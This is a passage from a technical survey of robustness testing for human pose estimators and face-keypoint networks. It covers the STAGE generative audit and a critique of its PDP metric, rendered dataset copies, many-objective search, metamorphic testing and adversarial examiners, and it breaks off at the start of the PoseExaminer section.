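Restyling lowered both detectors' scores more than the damage did. SDPose handles paintings better, apparently because it is built on Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a very wide range of pictures. When Liang and colleagues trained the same network from scratch, its score fell by 6.4 points on the original photographs and by 10.8 on the Monet versions. They also compared the internal features the pre-trained networks computed for 300 people, each shown in four styles. The features of Sapiens-1B, a smaller version, grouped the images mainly by style, while those of Stable Diffusion grouped them much less by style and more by person.

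These results fit the explanation that narrow training data causes failures, since the content of each picture stays the same and only its appearance becomes unfamiliar. The size of the drop is less certain because style transfer can shift an outline or smear a hand, which makes a reasonable prediction look wrong when compared with the original label. All of these tests are in 2D, so they don't measure errors in depth, and none of them can add clothing such as a coat.

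### How STAGE makes a pair of images

*Are Pose Estimators Ready for the Open World?* (Kister, Sárándi and colleagues, 2024) uses a text-to-image generator to make larger changes. Its toolkit, STAGE, produces two images of a person in the same 3D pose, meant to differ in one attribute, such as clothing, weather or age. It then compares a 3D estimator's error on the two.

The generator is a function $x=g(P,t,n)$, where $P$ is the 3D pose, $t$ is a text prompt and $n$ is the random noise from which the generator starts. The same three inputs always give the same image. STAGE makes a pair by keeping the pose and the noise and changing the prompt:

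$$x^{\text{base}}=g(P,t^{\text{base}},n),\qquad x^{\text{att}}=g(P,t^{\text{att}},n)$$

The base prompt describes an easy scene, with a white man or woman in a T-shirt and trousers in a city centre on a sunny day. The attribute prompt changes one item, for example by replacing the T-shirt and trousers with a coat. Using the same noise for both prompts keeps the background layout and the person's general appearance similar. Kister and colleagues also specify details that an experiment does not test, such as the time of day, because otherwise the generator would mix day and night scenes.

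Making the generator follow a 3D pose was the harder part. With a 2D skeleton as the only guide, an earlier generator sometimes swapped left and right limbs or drew the person from behind, because several 3D poses share the same 2D skeleton. STAGE therefore renders the SMPL body in the chosen pose and gives the generator three pictures of it:

- a depth map of the body alone, which fixes how far each part is from the camera and leaves the background free;
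- a colour-coded rendering in which each point on the body has its own colour, so that the generator can tell one body part from another;
- a 2D skeleton, which also made it possible to train on photographs that have only 2D labels, with the other two inputs set to zero.

Training on such photographs made the generator's clothes and backgrounds more varied. An earlier combination of depth and skeleton controls followed the pose well but tended to produce flat backgrounds and tight clothing, so it would be useless for testing estimators on people in coats.

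To check the images, Kister and colleagues generated a copy of part of 3DPW, using prompts that described the clothing and location in each real image. The PA-MPJPE of a version of MeTRAbs, an accurate estimator, was 13 mm higher on the generated images than on the real ones. The gap was 33 mm when only the 2D skeleton guided the generation. When they blurred faces, hands and feet and removed the backgrounds, the 13 mm gap shrank to 6.5 mm. They conclude that complicated backgrounds and badly drawn extremities cause much of this gap.

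Two filters then remove failed images. BLIP2, a model that answers questions about images, checks that the attribute is present. OpenPose, a 2D keypoint detector, checks the pose. STAGE rejects an image if any wrist, elbow, shoulder, knee or ankle is more than 50 pixels from where it should be, or if OpenPose finds more than one person. It makes up to 13 attempts for each pose before skipping it. If one image of a pair fails, STAGE discards both.

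The score is the percentage of degraded poses, PDP. Let $\text{MaxJE}(\hat P,P)$ be the maximum joint error of a predicted pose $\hat P$ after Procrustes alignment with the true pose $P$. For $N$ pairs of images,

$$\text{PDP}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\text{MaxJE}(\hat P_i^{\text{att}},P_i)-\text{MaxJE}(\hat P_i^{\text{base}},P_i)>\tau\big],\qquad \tau=50\text{ mm}$$

A pose counts as degraded if the error of its worst joint is more than 50 mm larger in the attribute image than in the base image. Because of the alignment, PDP does not measure errors in the direction the whole body faces.

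### Results of the STAGE audit

Kister and colleagues took 1,500 varied poses from AMASS, turned each body to face the camera, and kept the shoulders, elbows, wrists and ankles in view, so hidden joints should be rare in the base images. They tested ten models from seven families. The table below shows seven of the models, with the average over all ten in the last row. The first column of figures is MPJPE on the base images in millimetres, and the rest are PDP in percent.

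| Estimator | Base error | Clothing | Texture | Indoor places | Outdoor places | Weather and light | Personal attributes | Mean PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 122.5 | 29.1 | 29.3 | 19.7 | 15.8 | 17.4 | 12.9 | 20.7 |
| PARE | 118.8 | 21.7 | 18.4 | 15.8 | 13.3 | 13.0 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| PyMAF-X | 115.8 | 14.6 | 10.6 | 12.5 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 5.4 | 10.2 |
| BEDLAM-CLIFF | 113.1 | 23.4 | 19.4 | 20.8 | 17.3 | 15.5 | 15.6 | 18.7 |
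| SMPLer-X, largest | 104.8 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 18.6 | 14.4 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 12.7 |
| HMR 2.0 | 102.4 | 15.8 | 10.8 | 12.4 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| MeTRAbs | 89.8 | 22.9 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 17.1 | 15.9 | 11.3 | 17.3 |
| Average of all ten | 109.4 | 19.8 | 16.0 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 12.9 | 9.3 | 14.9 |

Clothing has the highest PDP for seven of the ten models. Among garments, coats and long jackets do the most harm, degrading up to 30% of predictions. Kister and colleagues name clothing and texture (the pattern on a shirt, such as flowers or checks) as the most harmful attributes, but their figures support this only for clothing. Indoor places have a higher average PDP than texture across the ten models, and texture has the higher PDP only for SPIN and PARE, two of the older estimators.

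All ten models degraded more often indoors than outdoors, although researchers commonly regard outdoor scenes as harder. That view may come from indoor studio datasets with plain backgrounds. The worst places were bars, restaurants and kitchens, where the generator often drew tables that hid part of the body. Changing one word in the prompt therefore often added an obstacle to the image, and the hidden limbs probably explain the error better than the room itself does.

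Among personal attributes, gender and age had more effect than ethnicity. BEDLAM-CLIFF was the most sensitive to these attributes, at 15.6%, even though its training images, all computer-generated, cover a range of skin tones.

Unlike in the tests on damaged photographs, accuracy and robustness did not go together here. MeTRAbs had the lowest base error of the ten models but a mean PDP of 17.3%, against 10.2% for HMR 2.0. In a later version of the audit, NLF-L, a large version of NLF, had the lowest base error and a PDP of 18.5%. PARE and PyMAF-X were trained on roughly the same datasets and differed by only 3 mm in base error, yet PyMAF-X had a third fewer degraded poses. Kister and colleagues attribute this to its design, which repeatedly compares the predicted body with the image and corrects the prediction. In the SMPLer-X family, whose models share one training set, mean PDP fell from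 17.1% for the smallest model to 12.7% for the largest.

PDP compares each estimator only with itself, so an estimator with a low PDP can still have a high error. Suppose one estimator's worst joint is 60 mm off in the base image and 115 mm off when the person puts on a coat, while another's is 130 mm off in both. Only the first estimator's pose counts as degraded, although its error is smaller in both images. Someone choosing an estimator for a machine would learn more from the share of attribute images in which the worst joint is off by more than a fixed distance.

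### How much of PDP is chance

PDP counts pairs that get worse and ignores pairs that get better. This makes it sensitive to chance. A changed prompt leads the generator to redraw folds, shadows and background objects that have nothing to do with the attribute, and these small differences push the estimator's error up in some pairs and down in others. Suppose that an attribute has no real effect, and that the change in maximum joint error is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected score is then

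$$\text{PDP}_0=100\,\big[1-\Phi(50/\sigma)\big]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is in millimetres. For $\sigma=30$ this gives 5%, for $\sigma=40$ it gives 11%, and for $\sigma=50$ it gives 16%. Such values are plausible. The average joint error on the base images is 68 to 91 mm even after alignment, so the error of the worst joint is larger still, and a random shift of a few centimetres would not be surprising.

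Kister and colleagues argue that flaws in the generated images do not affect their conclusions because the flaws occur in both sets. This would be a good defence of a difference between two averages, where random rises and falls cancel, but they don't cancel in a one-sided count such as PDP. A larger sample doesn't help either, because although Kister and colleagues show that PDP stabilises after a few hundred poses, the stable value still includes the chance component.

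A control experiment could measure that component by changing something irrelevant, such as replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym. Repeating the base prompt with the same noise would not work, because it produces the identical image and a PDP of zero. Another option is to count the poses that improve by more than 50 mm and subtract them. Kister and colleagues report neither a control nor this count.

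Their figures for personal attributes still give a rough idea of how much chance contributes. HMR 2.0 has a PDP of 5.3% for these attributes, which includes any real effect of gender and age, so chance probably contributes no more than about 5 points. Its PDP for clothing is three times as high. For BEDLAM-CLIFF, the figures are 15.6% for personal attributes and 23.4% for clothing, so chance could account for up to two thirds of its clothing result. These limits are only approximate, because adding a coat makes the generator redraw more of the picture than changing ethnicity does.

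The results for texture are the most doubtful. All patterns gave about the same PDP, which Kister and colleagues take to mean that any change of pattern matters. But a constant contribution from chance would produce the same result. Most outdoor places also had similar scores. The findings about coats and restaurants are better supported, because these stood out from other garments and rooms tested on the same poses.

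A high PDP may be a bad sign even when chance explains it. If an estimator's wrist position moves by more than 5 cm because the folds of a shirt look different, the estimator is unstable, which matters to anyone relying on it. But it would be wrong to conclude that the attribute in the prompt caused the change.

### What the filters remove and miss

The OpenPose filter may bias the results in the opposite direction. Kister and colleagues chose a 2D detector because filtering with a 3D estimator might have removed the most challenging images, but OpenPose raises the same concern to a lesser degree. When it can't find the limbs in an image, the person may be badly drawn, or well drawn but hard to see. The filter discards both kinds of image, including the second kind, which the audit is meant to find.

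The losses are large in some groups. To compare attributes fairly, Kister and colleagues kept only poses for which every attribute in a group had produced a valid pair. Of the 1,500 poses, 1,320 remained for indoor places, 1,085 for texture, 1,062 for outdoor places, 708 for clothing, 660 for personal attributes and 370 for weather and light. The weather and light group, which includes snow and night scenes, therefore lost three quarters of its poses. The moderate PDP for weather might be low partly because the filters removed the worst images before the estimators were tested. The published counts don't show which of the two filters rejected the missing images.

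The filter also lets through errors in the labels. Kister and colleagues trained the generator on 512-pixel crops and placed the camera so that the body just fits in the frame. If a standing person 1.7 m tall fills the image, 50 pixels corresponds to about 17 cm. A generated wrist could then be 17 cm from its labelled position and still pass, which is more than three times the 50 mm that counts as a degradation. A 2D check also can't detect a limb drawn at the wrong depth. In most tests these errors should affect both images of a pair about equally, but a long coat hides the legs, which makes it easier for the generator to misplace them. Some of the error measured under coats may therefore come from the generator.

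These biases partly offset each other, and it isn't clear which is larger, so PDP could overestimate or underestimate how often a coat causes a large error in real life. It is best used to compare attributes within a group, or estimators on the same images.

### Rendered copies of 3DPW and AIST++

Computer graphics offers tighter control than a text prompt. As groundwork for their automated search, Liu and colleagues made a copy of the 3DPW test set in which a rendered SMPL body replaces each real person. Their procedure has six steps:

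1. A segmentation network finds the pixels that belong to the person.
2. An inpainting network removes the person and fills the hole with plausible background.
3. A renderer draws the SMPL body from the dataset's reference labels onto that background, with a surface texture chosen to resemble the original person.
4. The segmentation network finds the pixels of the rendered body.
5. A comparison of the two outlines shows where an object had covered part of the real person.
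6. A patch that looks like the original object covers the same part of the rendered body.

They treated AIST++, the dance dataset, in the same way, but needed only the first three steps because nothing blocks the view of the dancers. Before that, they cleaned its labels because some were badly wrong on hard poses. They removed images whose 2D, 3D and SMPL labels disagreed, whose depth values jumped, or whose facial joints were impossibly far apart, then checked 1,000 of the remaining images by hand. From the clean images they selected 40,000 with unusual poses, a set they call cAIST-EXT.

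If rendered people were a poor substitute for real ones, an estimator's error should differ between the original and the copy. Liu and colleagues found only small differences. The figures are MPJPE in millimetres:

| Estimator | Dataset | Real images | Rendered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 3DPW | 96.9 | 93.9 |
| PARE | 3DPW | 82.0 | 79.6 |
| PARE, also trained on 3DPW | 3DPW | 74.5 | 75.8 |
| SPIN | cAIST-EXT | 133.7 | 124.1 |
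| PARE | cAIST-EXT | 117.5 | 111.4 |

Errors were mostly slightly lower on the rendered copies. Liu and colleagues partly attribute the difference on the dance images to their labels, since the real images have pseudo-ground-truth labels, while the rendered body matches its label exactly by construction. This would be consistent with label errors adding several millimetres to the measured error on unusual poses. The version of PARE trained on 3DPW did slightly worse on its copy, perhaps because some of what it had learned about the original images did not carry over to rendered people.

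A small gap between the average errors on rendered and real images is weaker evidence than it seems, because the effects of several differences could cancel. Rendered people look less natural, which should raise the error, but they also wear no loose clothing and have perfect labels, which should lower it. Similar averages also don't show that an estimator fails on the same images in both sets. They show only that rendering does not by itself cause large errors, which is enough for comparing one rendered set with another.

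Liu and colleagues then changed one property of the rendered 3DPW at a time and measured PARE's error. They kept everything else the same, including the pose and camera, and used no generator that could redraw the details.

To test the effect of clothing, they made 40 complete copies, each with a different texture on the body. On the five they consider most representative, PARE's MPJPE ranged from 78.3 to 84.3 mm. They conclude that ordinary clothing makes little difference in simple poses.

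Lighting mattered more, but only when images were darkened. PARE's error was 79.6 mm in the standard copy and stayed at about 79 mm however bright the image became. In darker images it rose gradually to 88.5 mm, then jumped to 102.6 mm at the darkest setting. Ma and colleagues likewise found that overexposure did the least harm of their ten kinds of damage, and they suggest that it leaves most of the visual information intact. The PARE results also suggest that an estimator that does well in tests that only brighten images may still do badly at night.

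The largest error came from a crowded background, where PARE's MPJPE was 119.9 mm, compared with 80.5 to 84.4 mm on four ordinary backgrounds. Liu and colleagues had given PARE the correct box around the person and cropped the image tightly, so it could not have picked the wrong person. A likely explanation is that parts of other people remained inside the crop and PARE mistook their limbs for the subject's. The test used one crowd picture behind many different poses, so the size of the effect could vary considerably with other crowds. Still, the average error rose by almost 40 mm, far more than any texture caused, and crowded scenes are normal in factories and hospitals.

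### Why the two studies disagree about clothing

Liu and colleagues find that PARE is fairly robust to common clothing, but clothing has the highest average PDP in the STAGE audit. Both teams tested PARE, so a difference between estimators does not explain the conflicting results.

In the rendered copies, clothing is a texture painted onto the bare SMPL surface, whereas STAGE's generator draws coats with volume. A painted coat has no hem or folds, doesn't change the body's outline and can't hide a knee. An experiment on painted bodies would therefore miss most of the effect of a winter coat or a hospital gown.

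STAGE's texture test changes only the pattern on a shirt, so comparing it with the clothing test shows roughly how much garment volume matters. For PARE, PDP was 21.7% for clothing and 18.4% for texture. The averages over all ten models were 19.8% and 16.0%. Volume thus seems to add 3 or 4 percentage points on average, and more for long coats. This estimate is approximate because the two groups kept different poses after filtering and the clothing group includes both bulky and less bulky garments.

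Some evidence from real images suggests that loose clothing makes pose and shape harder to estimate. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2025) observe in *ClothHMR* that the usual training sets lack loose garments. Their estimator first trims the clothing in the image to the outline of the body. On THuman2.0, a collection of scanned people in clothes, its MPJPE was 46.9 mm, compared with 58.1 mm for TokenHMR, the strongest earlier method in most of their tests. On 3DPW the difference was much smaller, 59.9 mm compared with 60.8 mm. The estimator also used joints, depth and outlines from a large vision model, so these comparisons can't show how much of the gain came from the trimming.

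Volume can't explain the disagreement about patterns, where both studies change only the surface. PARE has 18.4% degraded poses when STAGE changes the pattern on a shirt, yet its average error varies by only 6 mm across Liu and colleagues' textures. These results sound contradictory, but the two measures respond very differently to the same errors. Suppose that a new pattern makes 18.4% of poses worse, each by 100 mm at one wrist and 50 mm at the elbow, and leaves the others alone. With 14 joints, the MPJPE of an affected pose rises by $150/14\approx 11$ mm. The average over all images rises by

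$$0.184\times 11\approx 2\text{ mm}$$

which fits easily within the 6 mm range. If some of the 18.4% is chance, the average would move even less, because poses that improved would offset those that got worse. Most of the disagreement about patterns could therefore come from the choice of measure. It follows that Liu and colleagues' averages can't rule out large errors at single joints, and that STAGE's count is compatible with almost no change in average accuracy.

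The poses also differ, since 3DPW consists largely of everyday movements, while Kister and colleagues picked AMASS poses to be as varied as possible. PARE's average error was 79.6 mm on the rendered 3DPW and 118.8 mm on STAGE's base images. When the evidence for a pose is already weak, a confusing pattern may be enough to change the estimate. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues ran their search for difficult poses with different textures, they found that some poses were hard in certain clothes and easy in others.

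Computing PDP on the 40 rendered copies would separate these explanations. Only the texture differs between the copies, so the pattern would be the cause of any degraded pose. A PDP near zero would mean that most of STAGE's texture result came from chance or from its harder poses. Liu and colleagues report only averages for the copies. A similar test of coats would need a renderer that simulates cloth as a separate layer over the body.

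## Automated test generation from software engineering

Changing one factor at a time misses failures that occur only when several factors combine. A face network might work when a driver looks down and when the driver looks sideways, but misplace the mouth when the driver does both with a lamp on one side. Testing every combination is rarely practical. Ten settings for each of six factors give a million images, which would take more than two months to render at six seconds each. Software engineers have the same problem with ordinary programs, and one of their solutions is a search that uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones.

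### Black boxes and simulators

A tester who treats a network as a black box chooses its inputs and observes its outputs, without using its weights or internal activity. Testers often have no alternative, because the company that builds the product buys the network from a specialist who keeps those details private. Black-box tests also work unchanged on the network's next version or on a competitor's network. But the tester can't calculate which change to an image would raise the error fastest, and has to find out by trial.

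A simulator reduces the work each trial takes. An engineer marks each keypoint once on a 3D model of a face or body, and the simulator renders the model from any angle and computes where the marked points land in the image. Every image therefore comes with its true keypoints. The tester can also request a specific pose that a dataset may not contain, such as a head tilted by exactly 22 degrees. However, the search can find only failures that occur on images the simulator can render.

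### A separate goal for each keypoint

In *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to a network from IEE, a Luxembourg company that makes sensing systems for cars. IEE was developing a system that warns drivers or takes control of the car when they stop watching the road. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) describes one design, in which a network finds facial landmarks, the system uses them to crop out the eyes, and two further networks classify the direction of gaze. A badly misplaced eye corner could therefore cause errors in both the cropping and the gaze classification.

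The network that Ul Haq and colleagues tested marks 27 facial keypoints. For keypoint $i$ with true position $p_i$ and predicted position $\hat p_i$, the normalized error is

$$NE_i=\frac{\lVert \hat p_i-p_i\rVert}{\max(h,w)}$$

where $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the face in the image. A misprediction counts as severe if $NE_i\ge 0.05$, a limit that IEE's engineers chose for their application. On 2,738 ordinary test images from IEE's simulator, the average error was 0.018, well under the limit.

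A search for images with the highest average error would favour those on which every keypoint is somewhat wrong, and might never find severe errors on some keypoints. This is because the average, like MPJPE, can hide one badly misplaced point. Running a separate search for each of the 27 keypoints would avoid this problem but waste time on keypoints that no image can make the model misplace badly.

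Ul Haq and colleagues instead made each keypoint a goal of its own within a single search. The search controlled four settings: the roll, pitch and yaw of the head, each within 30 degrees of straight ahead, and the choice among ten 3D faces. Skin colour and the shapes of the nose and mouth came with the chosen face, so the search could not vary them independently. Their main algorithm, MOSA (Many-Objective Sorting Algorithm), is evolutionary and works as follows:

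1. It draws 27 random combinations of settings, as many as there are keypoints.
2. The simulator renders an image for each combination, the network predicts the keypoints, and the program computes their errors.
3. If an image causes a severe misprediction, MOSA stores it in an archive and marks that keypoint as done.
4. MOSA mixes the settings of existing images and changes them slightly at random to create new candidates.
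5. From the old and new candidates it selects the next 27. For each keypoint not yet done, it favours the image that comes closest to breaking it, even if the other keypoints in that image are accurate.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until every keypoint is done or the time runs out.

FITEST, a variant of MOSA, shrinks its set of candidates as it finds failures for more keypoints. This focuses the search on the remaining keypoints but leaves less variety to build on. In 20 two-hour runs, MOSA found failures for significantly more keypoints than FITEST. A randomly chosen MOSA run would do better than a randomly chosen FITEST run about 84% of the time.

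### What the 93% figure means

The evolutionary searches found a severe misprediction for more than 93% of the keypoints on average, and most of the algorithms found one for all 27 in at least one run. Random search reached 41%. A keypoint counts toward these percentages if just one image among hundreds causes a severe misprediction, so the average error on ordinary images could still be low.

The comparison with random search probably exaggerates the benefit of guidance. As Ul Haq and colleagues describe it, random search drew 27 images at a time and kept the best batch, whereas MOSA's archive collected the best image for each keypoint over the whole run. Five runs of a MOSA variant produced 3,854 images, or about 770 per run. If one random image in 100 causes a failure on a given keypoint, a batch of 27 contains such an image with probability $1-0.99^{27}\approx 24\%$, but a set of 770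 almost certainly does. Some of the gap between 41% and 93% could therefore come from the archive, and running random search with the same archive would show how much.

Ul Haq and colleagues caution that many of the mispredictions were unavoidable. Their error measure excludes keypoints that the head hides from the camera, but it includes those in shadow, where the image may contain too little information to locate the point. Because of these unavoidable errors, they use the percentages only to compare search algorithms, not to judge the network. They do not report how many errors were of this kind.

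More training images might correct an avoidable error, but an unavoidable one calls for a change to the system around the network, such as better lighting, a second camera or a rule to ignore keypoints in shadow. An unavoidable error can still lead to injury if the system relies on the prediction.

One way to decide how far a test may alter an image is to use human performance. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that a change to an image should not affect a vision system if it does not affect a person's decision. They asked about 2,000 people to recognise cars in pictures altered in eight ways, including blur, frost and changes in brightness, and estimated how strong each change could be before people's accuracy suffered. A program can then test a network only within that range, and any loss of accuracy counts as avoidable.

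Hu and colleagues tested image classifiers, but their idea would also apply to keypoints. Annotators could mark keypoints on the simulator's shadowed faces without seeing the true positions, and the distance between their marks and those positions would be a reasonable error target for the network. People can often infer where a hidden elbow is from the shoulder and hand, so a network's error on a hidden joint can still count as a failure.

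### Readable rules for failures

To learn which conditions an engineer should avoid, Ul Haq and colleagues used the 3,854 images to fit a regression tree for each keypoint. A regression tree repeatedly splits the images by one setting, such as pitch above or below a certain angle, so that images in the same branch have similar errors. Each branch can be read as a rule. The trees had about 26 nodes on average, and their predicted errors were off by 0.01 on average.

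The worst keypoint was number 26, on the mouth. For face 9, its average error was 0.04 when the pitch was below 18.41 degrees. The tree also produced this rule:

$$\text{face}=9,\quad \text{pitch}\ge 18.41^\circ,\quad \text{roll}<-22.31^\circ,\quad 17.06^\circ\le\text{yaw}<19^\circ\;\Rightarrow\;\overline{NE}=0.71$$

The network misplaced the point by 71% of the size of the face when this person's head was turned down and to the side within a narrow range of angles. A test that varied only pitch or only yaw could easily have missed that range.

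The rule gives the conditions of the failure but not its cause. Ul Haq and colleagues moved the light in one of these images and confirmed that a shadow was responsible. The tree could not have included the shadow because the search never varied the light. Likewise, a rule about face 9 doesn't show whether its brown skin, broad face or uneven mouth makes the point harder to find. Separating these would take a controlled experiment like those in the previous section.

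The results also do not show how often the network fails on real drivers. IEE had trained it on 18,120 images from the same simulator, and Ul Haq and colleagues did not study transfer to photographs. The failures are still useful for debugging. After testing earlier versions of the network in this way, IEE added more faces to the training data and doubled the number of hidden layers. The tests also exposed a fault in the simulator, where the surface texture had shifted relative to the points that defined the labels, causing errors that at first looked like the network's.

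A later project with IEE started from photographs instead. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) took real images on which a network failed and grouped them by similarities in the network's internal activity, so this step was no longer black-box. An evolutionary search then made the simulator produce images similar to each group, some of which the network got wrong and some right. Comparing the two sets helps to separate causes from coincidences, such as all the failing faces having blue eyes. The comparison produced rules describing ranges in which accuracy dropped by up to 80%.

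### Metamorphic testing

Photographs from the place of use would show conditions that a simulator leaves out, but they come without true keypoints. Metamorphic testing gets around this by comparing a network's predictions with each other. The tester changes an image in a way that has a predictable effect on the correct answer. If $T$ is the change to the image $x$ and $T^*$ the matching change to the keypoints, a correct network $f$ satisfies

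$$f(T(x))=T^*(f(x))$$

For a mirrored image, $T^*$ reflects every keypoint and swaps left and right, because a left wrist looks like a right wrist in a mirror. For a conversion to greyscale, $T^*$ leaves the keypoints unchanged. If the two sides of the relation differ by more than a set tolerance, at least one of the predictions is wrong, although the test can't show which.

Some studies use such changes but still compare the results with labels. In *Robustness Evaluation in Hand Pose Estimation Models using Metamorphic Testing*, Pu, Chong and Lim (2023) covered, darkened, brightened and blurred labelled photographs of hands. With diagonal motion blur, the BodyHands detector missed more than 80% of hands on average, and Google's MediaPipe Hands missed at least 50%.

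In *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025), Duran, Laurent and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin and Dublin City University describe a way to test pose estimators without labelled images. They tested MediaPipe Holistic, a widely used Google system that marks the body, hands and face. They applied changes such as mirroring, rotation, blur, lower resolution and altered colours, in about 120 settings. The test images were 55,775 frames from PHOENIX, a sign-language dataset recorded against a plain background, and 835 film frames from FLIC. Unlike PHOENIX, FLIC has hand-labelled keypoints, so they could use it to compare their method with ordinary testing.

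For the body, Duran and colleagues measured the median distance between expected and predicted keypoints, in units of shoulder width. If the system found a person in only one of the two images, the error counted as infinite. The median is lenient because 16 of the 33 body points could be anywhere without affecting it. They chose it to limit the influence of outliers, and their method lets the user substitute the maximum.

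The results depended heavily on the images. At a tolerance of 0.2 shoulder widths, mirroring or greyscale broke the rule on 43% of the film frames but only 0.01% of the PHOENIX frames. On PHOENIX, the system was much less consistent for hands than for bodies. In 8% to 13% of frames, depending on the hand and the change, it found the hand in only one of the two versions. A test of body points alone would have missed these failures, although hands matter most in sign language.

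On FLIC, the system's predictions for the unaltered images were off by more than 0.2 shoulder widths on about 23% of frames, according to the labels. The table shows how well the metamorphic tests identified those frames at the same tolerance, in percent of all frames:

| Change | Broke the rule | Broke the rule and wrong by the labels | Wrong by the labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 15.5 | 10.8 | 12.6 |
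| Greyscale | 38.5 | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| All settings | 99.7 | 23.1 | 0.2 |

Duran and colleagues conclude that their method finds more failures than testing with labels. The last row supports this only weakly, because each frame had about 120 chances to break a rule, and a test that flags nearly every frame does little to identify the bad ones. The rotation rule may also be faulty. The overlaps between rules that Duran and colleagues report imply that a 10-degree rotation broke the rule on about 98% of film frames and on no PHOENIX frames. A good system should not fail so often on such a mild tilt, so the way the test computes expected positions in the film frames is worth checking.

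Mirroring is more informative. According to the labels, the system was wrong on about 70% of the frames that mirroring flagged, but mirroring missed more than half of the frames on which the system was wrong. A system passes the test if it makes the same mistake in both images. In most of the frames with errors according to the labels, the predictions were off by more than a full shoulder width, so the system may often have marked a different person from the one the annotators chose, and it could pick that same person again in the mirror image. Similarly, an estimator whose pose prior straightens a bent knee would probably do so in the mirror image too. Metamorphic testing is therefore better at detecting unstable predictions than consistent errors, which is a serious limitation if rare poses cause consistent errors.

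Metamorphic checks can also guide a search. Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, searched for simulated Mars landscapes that a terrain-labelling network labelled inconsistently when they flipped the image. The failures they found were about as severe and varied as those from a search that used the true labels. This method could be useful with text-to-image generators, which produce more realistic scenes than most simulators but don't supply exact labels.

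### Adversarial examiners

Computer vision researchers developed a similar kind of search from work on adversarial attacks. Shu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, compared it to an interview in which the examiner follows up on weak answers instead of giving everyone the same written test. For $N$ objects $z_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, their score is

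$$E=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{s\in\mathcal S}L\big(f(g(z_i,s)),y_i\big)$$

where $g$ renders the object under viewing conditions $s$, $f$ is the network and $L$ measures its error. An ordinary test would average over conditions. The maximum makes the score depend on the worst conditions within the allowed range $\mathcal S$, and the examiner tries to find them.

Shu and colleagues let the examiner vary nine factors, such as the brightness of the lights and the position of the camera. One version of the examiner was a small network trained by reinforcement learning. Settings that caused larger errors earned it a higher reward, which made it more likely to choose them in later attempts. After 500 rounds, the average probability that the classifier ResNet-34 assigned to the correct object had fallen from 69% to 13%.

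To check that the examiner could find a real weakness, Shu and colleagues deliberately created one by training a classifier without views from far above or below. The failures the examiner found clustered at those two viewpoints. However, some of the examiner's other finds may be errors that no training could correct. Bowls and barrels were among the easiest objects to make the classifier get wrong, because they look much the same from below.

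*Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* (Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to 62 continuous settings: 30 for the shape of a face, 30 for its surface appearance and two for the direction of the head. The network had to recognise two rendered images as the same person. On 1,000 random pairs, one network was right 99.9% of the time. Of 100 searches of up to 200 rounds each, 51 found a pair that it got wrong. Ruiz and colleagues report an accuracy of 49%, but this is the share of searches that found no error, so it can't be compared directly with accuracy on random pairs.

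The search found 51 errors in 12,587 images tested, while random sampling found one in 1,000. The search's error rate was therefore about four times as high, but this ratio is unreliable because random sampling found only one error. The search's advantage was clearer on another network, where 42 of 100 searches found an error and 1,000 uniformly random pairs produced none.

Ruiz and colleagues also looked for failure regions, which are connected ranges of settings where the network is always wrong. Starting from one failure, their program tested neighbouring points on a grid, then the neighbours of each new failure, until it reached points where the network was right. A region matters more than an isolated point because a real face is unlikely to match any single combination of settings exactly. The researchers demonstrated this search with just two settings and found a failure region in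 only one of the networks they compared.

### Why bodies are harder to search

Body pose has many more degrees of freedom than the head posture in IEE's tests. Liu and colleagues leave out the hands and still need 63 numbers for the articulated pose, three for each of 21 joints. A grid with only three values for each number would have $3^{63}\approx10^{30}$ points, so the method Ruiz and colleagues used to map regions is infeasible here.

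Ruiz and colleagues already searched 62 settings, so the number of settings is not the only difficulty in searching body poses. They kept their face settings within two standard deviations of the average, which usually gives a plausible face. But joint angles chosen independently can bend a knee backwards or push an arm through the chest, and an error on an impossible body is not evidence of errors on real people. The angles also interact, since the joints above the elbow affect whether a given elbow angle hides the hand. A body search therefore needs to keep poses possible without excluding unfamiliar ones.

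The output also differs, because a face recognition network is either right or wrong about a pair of images, whereas a pose estimator's error varies continuously. The tester must therefore decide how large an error counts as a failure. Some large errors are unavoidable because several 3D poses fit the same image. PoseExaminer, Liu and colleagues' search method, has to deal with all of these problems.

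More recent test generators have mostly addressed other tasks. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) steers an image generator towards pictures that cause a chosen failure, which removes the need for a conventional simulator. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) tests robot navigation networks with an evolutionary search that uses explanations of the network's output to decide what to change. Its median success rate was 70%, compared with 54% for the same kind of search without the explanations. A run took about 1.6 hours on a laptop.

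*PoseDreamer* (2026) is closer to the problem, but it generates images of people for training rather than testing. It predicts which poses an estimator will handle poorly and generates more images of them. A test generator for bodies would have to guard against its faults. In complex poses such as yoga, it sometimes draws deformed or extra limbs, or bends a leg that should be straight. A search for large errors would tend to select these images, because an estimator that correctly reports the bent leg would appear to be wrong.

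## PoseExaminer: searching for poses that an estimator gets wrong

PoseExaminer, a test program that Liu and colleagues published in 2023, works in two phases. In phase one, 320 small programs called agents start from different poses, and each searches for a pose that the estimator gets badly wrong. In phase two, each successful agent expands its pose into a failure region, where the error stays above 90 mm throughout.

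The program treats the estimator as a black box. In the main experiment, the rendered person has an average build and faces the camera against a white background, with nothing blocking the view. Each body part has a different texture, so the limbs are easy to tell apart. Because everything except the pose is kept easy, a large error almost certainly comes from the pose.
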